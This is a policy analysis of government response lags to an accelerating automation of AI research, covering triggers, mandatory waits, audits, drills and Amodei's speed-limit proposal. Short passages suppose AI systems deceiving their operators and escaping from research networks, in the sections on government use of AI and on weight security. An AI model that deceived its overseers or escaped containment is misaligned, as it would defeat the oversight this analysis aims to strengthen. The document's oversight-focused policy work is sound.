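| Halt under a new law | 3 + 14 + 6 + 0 = 23 | In time | Decision exceeds it alone | Decision and implementation each exceed it |
| Verified agreement with China | 3 + 18 + 42 + 0 = 63 | Implementation exceeds it alone | Decision and implementation each exceed it | Decision and implementation each exceed it |
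| Defences | 3 + 6 + 3 + 18 = 30 | In time | Effect exceeds it alone | Decision and effect each exceed it |

With three years to respond, every measure is ready in time except the agreement, which has to wait for verification tools. With one year, a new law is late because of the delay in deciding, and the defences are late because of the delay in taking effect. With four months, no measure is ready in time, and for three of the four measures the decision alone takes too long.

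Recognition by itself never takes longer than any of the windows here, but it can also determine which column a government is in. A government that waits until progress has visibly doubled, instead of acting on a warning at full automation, loses more than half of its time to respond. That moves it most of the way from the middle column to the last one, where even a voluntary pause comes too late.

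Changing the assumptions changes some of these results.

| Changed assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Every lag is half as long | The pause fits four months, the new law fits a year (11.5 months) and the agreement fits three years (31.5). Defences take 15 months and still miss a year. |
| Every lag is twice as long | The pause takes 12 months and is the only measure that fits any window. Recognition now exceeds the four-month window alone. |
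| Congress has already passed the law and an agency has hired staff, so decision and implementation take a month each | The halt takes five months, which fits a year but misses four months by one. Recognition is the longest lag left. |
| Engineers build verification tools during the talks and need only 24 months | The agreement takes 3 + 24 = 27 months and fits three years. |
| Defences take six months to work, as software repairs might | They take 18 months in total and miss a year, though no lag exceeds it alone. |

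Even if every lag were half as long, a new law would still take too long to decide on in a four-month window, and verification tools would still take too long to build in a one-year window. The conclusion about defences is weaker, because their effect lag would fall to nine months and would no longer exceed a year alone.

The row with the law already in place matters most for the argument about recognition. Preparation can remove most of the decision and implementation lags, but the recognition lag then keeps the response outside the window. Shortening that lag by one more month would bring the halt within the window. The case for focusing on recognition is therefore stronger when a government has prepared.

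Two indicators would help show which column applies. Sarma and colleagues propose that people revise their assumptions about long timelines when AI can complete software projects of several weeks alone, or when it does more than half of AI research. METR's trend reaches two working weeks in the spring of 2027, though only at a 50% success rate, and Anthropic's share of research done with high-level supervision had reached 26% in August. If AI passes both thresholds and progress speeds up with it, people who expect a window of years should expect a shorter one. If AI passes both but progress stays at about twice its old pace, people who expect months should expect a longer window.

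How researchers use the time AI saves them would also be worth tracking. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. If that continues through several generations of models, the pace of research will still be limited by how fast people can work, even if AI does most of today's tasks.

### A clear lead and a close race

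Most of the table assumes that one government's response is enough, but that depends on how close other countries are. If American companies lead by eight months, as IFP estimates, and their rivals keep up their pace, a six-month American halt would leave the United States two months ahead. If the lead is only one month, the same halt would leave it five months behind.

If the United States has the longer lead, it can start a halt alone, and in a one-year window the obstacle to a halt under a new law is the time it takes to decide on one. In a close race, a halt that doesn't cover the rival achieves little, so the measure that matters is a verified agreement, which would take more than three years to implement, longer than even the longest window.

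Even eight months would probably be too short to finish the safety work, because Clymer and colleagues expect most safety practices to take more than two years to prepare. A government that halts alone would probably have to use the time to bring its rival into an agreement instead.

In the Intelligence Rising games, late negotiations under time pressure usually failed to satisfy both states. In the few games where the sides agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, they often defected. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the best chances came from early recognition, years of building trust, and agreements with thorough verification. That conclusion combines three of the four positions, and acting on it would require a government to start long before the window opened.

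A long lead can also be dangerous. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the most advanced AI. Sometimes one bloc led in AI and the other in hacking, and the hackers stole the leader's research. An eight-month lead that makes Washington feel safe may make Beijing feel it has to act before the time runs out. The AI 2027 exercise provides little evidence about a secure lead, since China has already stolen the weights when play begins.

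The most useful evidence would be the size of the gap in AI research ability between American and foreign developers, which no published figure measures. The view that one government can manage alone would be weaker if a developer in another country matched an unreleased American model within three months, or if intelligence agencies found stolen weights in use. It would be stronger if the gap grew to more than a year while American research accelerated. China's reaction to a real pause would also be useful evidence, but OpenAI's pause in September lasted only 11 days, which was too short to show whether a rival would stop as well.

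### When one lag changes another

Each lag depends partly on the others, so we can't add them up as if officials could shorten one without changing the rest.

Weak evidence prolongs the argument about what to do. Suppose officials accept a rough warning after one month and then argue about their response for 12. If they instead spent three more months on an independent assessment, they would argue for only six. Recognition would then take four months instead of one, but the total would fall from 13 months to 10. Anyone who measured only the recognition lag would conclude that the government had become slower.

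How much a government knows about AI research also depends on its earlier decisions. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring standard reports on automated research, and independent evaluation of AI systems before companies use them internally. Shamir and colleagues add that governments could use funding and purchasing to get more information from developers. A government has to decide to take each of these steps, and a reporting rule also needs an agency with staff to read the results. A government that learns about an acceleration a year late may have failed to decide on a reporting law two years earlier, so the same delay could count as a delay in recognition or a delay in decision.

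Officials can start some of the work before they know exactly what has happened. The players in Robot Insurgency identified steps that made sense whoever was behind the attack, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

Because of these links, the time saved sometimes can't be attributed to a single lag. Suppose a government that needs a new law, as in the second row of the first table, considers two preparations. One is a monthly report from each company on the speed of its research. The other is a trigger, written into law in advance, that requires a halt when research passes a certain speed. The time savings are again assumptions.

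| Preparation | Recognition (months) | Decision (months) | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 14 | 0 |
| Monthly reports only | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Trigger only | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 15 |

Reports alone save little time, because Congress still has to write the law. A trigger alone saves only a little more, because officials and companies argue about whether research has reached the speed that sets it off. With both, officials can read the reported figure and apply the rule. The two preparations save 15 months together, nine more than the sum of their separate savings (six months). Those nine months depend on having both, so nobody can sensibly assign them to either recognition or decision.

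A government looking for a single binding lag would test the preparations one at a time and pick the trigger, because it saves four months rather than two. If it then stopped, it would miss most of the time it could save. Officials in the European exercises ended up asking for both agreed thresholds and an independent capacity to evaluate models, for much the same reason: a threshold is of little use if only the developer can tell whether anyone has crossed it.

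A war game could measure how strong these links are. Chan and colleagues want governments to simulate an intelligence explosion. The organisers could give some groups regular data, some an agreed trigger, some both and some neither, and time how long each takes to agree on a response. If having both speeds groups up only by about as much as the two separate gains added together, the lags are nearly independent and ranking them makes sense. If either preparation alone hardly helps but groups with both finish far sooner, anyone who favours a single binding lag should give up that framing.

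## Where preparation should go under each answer

A government preparing this year has to spend money and political effort before it knows which delay will matter most. The most useful measures depend on which of the four answers is right, and several achieve little without others.

### Reports, inspectors and whistleblowers

If slow recognition is the delay that matters most, companies should report regularly on how fast their research is moving and how much of it AI does. Chan and colleagues suggest a standard set of indicators covering signs that an intelligence explosion has begun (such as AI's share of research contributions), how a company decides to expand its internal use of a new model, and what has gone wrong with models it already uses internally. IFP's longer list includes the gap between a company's internal and public models, how often people check each kind of AI work, and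 how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed.

Standard indicators would let officials compare companies, which the mismatched figures of mid-2026 did not.

The reports would have to be frequent. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, asks what could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. On METR's trend, time horizons grow by about 20% in one month and nearly 80% in three. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators in real time because they trust a combination of imperfect signals more than any single measure. For instance, leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release.

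Somebody also has to check the numbers, and auditors inside a company could read the records behind a report and question the researchers the same day. At the average cost per employee in IFP's proposed budget for CAISI, the 50 supervisors in the earlier estimate would cost about $23 million a year. But auditors inside a company can still miss the danger. Chan and colleagues compare them to the examiners of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks. Its examiners were working full-time inside the largest of those banks before the 2008 financial crisis.

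Protecting whistleblowers takes even less money. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from May 2025, would strengthen protections for people who report security weaknesses, lawbreaking or dangers to the public. California already protects employees who reasonably believe that their company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. But an engineer who sees research triple in speed may not believe that either is happening, and so may not be protected. A rule requiring companies to report the speed of their research would close this gap, because hiding it would then be illegal.

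An official who has all this information can still do nothing with it.

### A trigger, from indicator to expiry

People who think slow decisions are the delay that matters most want governments to debate their response now, before the evidence arrives. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing assumptions. IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines with "if-then" commitments, under which breaching a risk threshold would make the government consider moving resources away from automated research. But under both proposals, officials would still have to make the main decision after the trigger or threshold was reached.

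A default action would leave less to decide, because it starts on a fixed date unless a named official stops it. If the government can't decide, the action goes ahead. Anyone who wants to prevent it has to take responsibility for doing so.

Congress tried a default like this in 2011, when it scheduled automatic spending cuts in case its joint committee on the deficit failed to agree. The committee failed, and Congress postponed the cuts by two months. They began in March 2013, and Congress softened them later that year. The default took effect despite the deadlock, but the threat of it had not made the two parties agree, and legislators could still change it afterwards.

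No government has a trigger of this kind for AI research. In the invented example below, auditors inside each leading company report three indicators every month:

- The company's models are improving at least three times as fast as they did in 2024 and most of 2025.
- AI completes more than half of the company's research work with only high-level supervision.
- More than half of the computing power for experiments goes to experiments that AI designed.

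The law has to specify how many of these indicators must cross their thresholds. Suppose research is running away in one month out of 50, and each indicator crosses its threshold in 80% of those months and 10% of the others. If the indicators' errors are independent, the possible rules compare as follows.

| Rule | False alarm in an ordinary month | Alarm in a month of real acceleration | Chance that an alarm is real |
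|---|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator | 27% | 99% | 7% |
| Any two | 3% | 90% | 40% |
| All three | 0.1% | 51% | 91% |

Requiring any two of the three indicators is a reasonable compromise, but most alarms are still false, and the chance of at least one false alarm in an ordinary year is 29%. The real figures would probably be worse, because all three indicators rely on one company's records and a single mistake could affect them all. The default action therefore has to be one that does little harm if a false alarm triggers it.

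In this example, the company's research staff may not use any model that the company finishes after the alarm, except to test its safety. Older models can still do research, and customers keep every product they have. Research may stay as fast as it was at the alarm, but better models can't speed it up further. The rule applies to certain models, as OpenAI's pause in September did.

| Day | Step |
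|---|---|
| 0 | Auditors report that two indicators are over the line |
| 2 | The director of CAISI informs the company and the commerce secretary |
| 7 | Deadline for the company to show that a measurement is wrong |
| 14 | The restriction begins, unless the secretary has overruled it in writing and given Congress the reasons |
| 104 | The restriction ends, unless the secretary renews it once for 90 days; anything longer needs a vote in Congress |
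| 104 to 164 | Research staff get the newer models in stages, oldest first |

The final stage is there because the company may have finished several stronger models during the restriction. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that a limit leads to rapid progress later if it ends suddenly and developers can catch up to where they would have been without it. Giving researchers all the new models on one day would risk such a jump.

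The 14 days before the restriction starts are only part of the delay. Suppose Anthropic's pace rose from 29 points a year on its index to 45, three times the old pace of about 15. It would take more than five weeks for its models' lead over the present trend to match the gap that can exist between two models available on the same date. With up to a month's wait for the next report and then the 14 days, the restriction would begin roughly 7 to 12 weeks after the pace changed. The other two indicators might give an earlier warning. Even 12 weeks is far quicker than the 14 months a new law might take, but only if Congress has already passed the law that contains the trigger.

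Companies could also game the indicators with the same token human approvals that would get around a ban on AI-directed research. Even an indicator that nobody games can become outdated. If AI does half of the research but progress stays at its usual pace, the indicator would keep setting off alarms, and officials would overrule them out of habit. The agency should review the thresholds every six months and keep the old ones in force until it replaces them.

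### Powers, staff and drills

If implementation is the delay that matters most, officials need to be able to carry out an order on the day they receive it. That requires legal authority, trained staff and a written plan.

IFP wants the White House to make the Commerce Department the lead agency on advanced AI, with CAISI as the central source of expertise for the agencies that handle biological, cyber and financial risks. Settling these roles in advance would take little effort and save some time in a crisis.

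Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for several scenarios, including loss of control over AI, geopolitical instability and major labour market disruption. A plan for halting automated research could be short, with the text of the order, phone numbers for the duty officers at each company and data centre, and a list of the research jobs they can stop without affecting anything else.

Plans also need practice. Twice a year, an inspector could pick one research job at each company, order it stopped without notice, and time the response. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September when the company needed it, and a drill might have exposed the fault. The company would lose some computing time in each drill.

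Governments could also use AI to speed up their own work, as Chan and colleagues suggest. An AI system could read a company's logs or draft an order in minutes. But if the emergency is that AI systems are deceiving the people who run them, officials would have good reason to distrust what the AI produces.

This preparation matters even if the government acts late. Leicht expects that politicians without precise tools will use blunt ones, such as closing a laboratory or two, banning new models, or telling chief executives that self-improvement is now illegal. But no drill can make a president use the power, and an American inspector can't order a foreign data centre to stop.

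### Security, early limits and defences

If effect lag matters most, preparation should go towards protecting the weights before anyone steals them. IFP wants the Pentagon, intelligence agencies, CAISI and government-funded research centres to agree on security guidelines and try them out in a government facility. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring that some automated research take place on networks with no outside connection, which would make it harder for thieves to break in and for AI systems to escape. This would make research slower and less convenient, since researchers could no longer move models and data around freely.

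Good security has a limited effect on how long a government has to respond. If rivals would need four months to build a matching model themselves, even perfect protection of the weights can't delay them longer than that.

Governments can also intervene before training. An order that prevents a training run has almost no effect lag, so a review at that point is worth more than one before release. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so officials would have to rely on forecasts from smaller models and on the size of the planned run, and they would probably stop some harmless models.

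The defences IFP supports include Operation Patchlight, a proposed three-year national effort to find and repair weaknesses in widely used open-source software. IFP also wants an early-warning system for new pathogens, costing $80 million a year, and a legal requirement for DNA manufacturers to screen customers and orders.

The timing is difficult, however. IFP expected Chinese organisations to be widely using a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, and it estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months. At that rate, they would double seven times during Operation Patchlight, so the project would have to start with the software that hospitals and power grids depend on.

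IFP also points out that better defences raise the level of capability at which a slowdown becomes necessary. This lengthens the response window too, because models take longer to become dangerous.

### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. On 30 November, Amodei followed with an essay outlining a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI.

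In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) quotes the details. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new leading model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release, training run or internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk, but would have to follow a defined procedure.

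The assessments, tests and evaluators would mainly shorten the recognition lag, and the blocking power would shorten the implementation lag. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". States could then still pass stricter rules, even if Congress were deadlocked. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability alone can't ensure safety.

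The speed limit would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. American merger law similarly requires companies to report a large merger and usually wait 30 days before completing it, so that officials can examine it.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on companies to keep releasing models. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks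 a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 staff are moving to safety and security work, including some senior people who led capabilities work.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to the September essay on the grounds that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself. The objection applies to the voluntary wait, since Anthropic chose its length and decides which models it covers. It is weaker against the proposed law, which would let an agency extend the wait.

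### A wait against the lags

A compulsory wait slows the technology, which lengthens the window W. It doesn't make officials notice, decide or act faster, so the total delay T stays the same. The response is in time if T is no greater than the original W plus the time the wait adds.

That added time can differ from the length of the wait. In Lifland's model, the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to an AI model, however small. A wait of 60 to 90 days postpones the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are midpoints of very wide ranges. A 14-day wait postpones the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of office work by about four.

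The wait matters more as progress speeds up. On METR's present trend, the newest model has about 1.6 times the time horizon of one finished 75 days earlier. If progress were five times faster, it would have more than ten times the horizon, and the company's researchers would have to work without that model. This is probably part of why the later milestone moves further than the earlier one.

The next table adds two months to the windows from the previous section. In the second row, Congress has already passed the law and the agency has hired its staff.

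| Measure | Total delay (months) | Window (months) | Result without the wait | Result with the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause by companies that cooperate | 6 | 4 | 2 months late | Just in time |
| Halt under a law already in force | 5 | 4 | 1 month late | In time by 1 month |
| Halt under a new law | 23 | 12 | 11 months late | 9 months late |
| Defences | 30 | 12 | 18 months late | 16 months late |

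The wait therefore mainly helps a government carry out responses it has already prepared. It would also give inspectors time to work. METR's eleven-week assessment would fit into a 90-day wait, but not a 60-day or 14-day one.

A law requiring the wait would also be subject to decision lag. If Congress took 14 months from now to pass it, the rule would begin in February 2028, after Anthropic reaches near-full automation in Todd's extrapolation. Anthropic's voluntary wait avoids that delay but binds only Anthropic, and Constantin notes that Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models a day before Amodei's essay.

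Postponing the training run by six weeks seems to delay dangerous capabilities by much less than that. Amodei called the postponement "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's model puts the delay at only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods while the run is on hold, so they make up most of the lost time. The security work may be more valuable than the delay.

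Lifland also thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably an international agreement. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. If Lifland is right, a 90-day wait is useful mainly as practice and as time to negotiate.

### What two published lists assume

Chan et al. and IFP recommend many of the same things, but their recommendations tend to address different lags. IFP's 23 recommendations divide roughly as follows, though a few could go in more than one row.

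| Main purpose | Number of IFP's recommendations |
|---|---|
| Implementation: agency capacity and ways to verify agreements | 8 |
| A longer window: export controls, chip tracking, energy and data centres | 6 |
| Recognition: disclosure and intelligence on foreign AI | 3 |
| Effect: cyber and biological defences, weight security | 3 |
| Cooperation with other governments | 2 |
| Decision: guidelines with thresholds | 1 |

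By this count, IFP treats implementation as the delay that matters most, and the lack of technology to verify compliance with an international agreement as the worst part of it. IFP wants the government to be able to carry out a slowdown, though it says it isn't arguing for one now.

Chan and colleagues insist on preparing measures in advance, which implicitly treats decision lag as the main constraint today. Once the measures are ready, most of the remaining delay is the wait for evidence, which explains why visibility into the companies comes first on their list.

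Chan and colleagues disagree with IFP most clearly about disclosure. They lean towards compulsory reports on automated research, while IFP wants companies to publish the indicators voluntarily and would reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management and incidents. If recognition is the delay that matters most, IFP's approach is weaker, because the company with the most to hide can choose not to publish.

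IFP's list also depends on its selection criteria. Measures had to target serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, be worthwhile even if automated research proves harmless, avoid penalising cautious developers, and avoid creating a regulator that somebody could misuse. Halts and default actions do badly on several of these criteria, so IFP could recommend little about slow decisions even if it believed they were the worst problem.

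### Measures that pay under several answers

Some measures are useful whichever lag turns out to bind.

| Measure | Recognition | Decision | Implementation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors inside companies | Notice changes early | Confirm that a trigger has tripped | Know which jobs to stop | Check how well the weights are protected |
| Technical staff in government | Interpret reports | Compare the options | Carry out orders | Help to plan defences |
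| Verification tools | Reveal hidden research | Make a narrow agreement possible | Check compliance | Little |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Bring out what companies hide | Little | Little | Little |
| Default actions | Little | Replace a new debate | Little | Little |
| Vaccine factories | Little | Little | Little | Shorten the wait for protection |

Auditors inside companies are the most widely useful measure, and they are cheap compared with the cost of training a leading model. The measures in the lower half are useful in fewer cases, but that is no reason to leave them out. Protecting whistleblowers costs almost nothing, and vaccine factories are useful in any pandemic. The default action is the riskiest of the three because it helps only if decision lag is the limiting delay, and it does harm if the alarm is false.

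### The costs of acting early or wrongly

A government that halts research too early may gain little. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can time a pause precisely, and that a pause before the critical period could even leave less time during it. The paper favors measures that officials can adjust, such as a cap that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate.

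Leicht distinguishes between limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that a developer must meet before continuing, and limits on how much progress a company may make in a given time. Lifland favours a cap on computing power for AI research. Leicht thinks limits on inputs are easy to measure but fairly easy to game. For example, a company could record its researchers' use of a model as ordinary customer traffic. Amodei's wait has a similar weakness if it covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", because a company could release ten small improvements instead of one large one.

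Emergency powers can also favour one company. If a model's capability triggers them, they apply first to the leading company, and its rivals can catch up while it waits. Officials who overrule some triggers and not others would be choosing the winner, and this administration has already tried to punish one developer. The law could reduce the risk of favouritism by setting the same thresholds for everyone, requiring published reasons for every exception, and letting a court review exceptions quickly. Lifland doubts that a procedure can remove contested judgements from decisions to block a model, because the science of measuring the risk is too weak, but would still give the government the power to block one.

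The greatest harm from delaying advanced AI may be that its benefits arrive later. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a quarter of those deaths, a two-month delay would lead to about 2.5 million more deaths. The true figure could be much lower, because trials and manufacturing might hold treatments up anyway. But if the estimate is right, the delay would have to prevent at least that many deaths to be worthwhile. It could do so, for example, by cutting a quarter of a percentage point from the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people.
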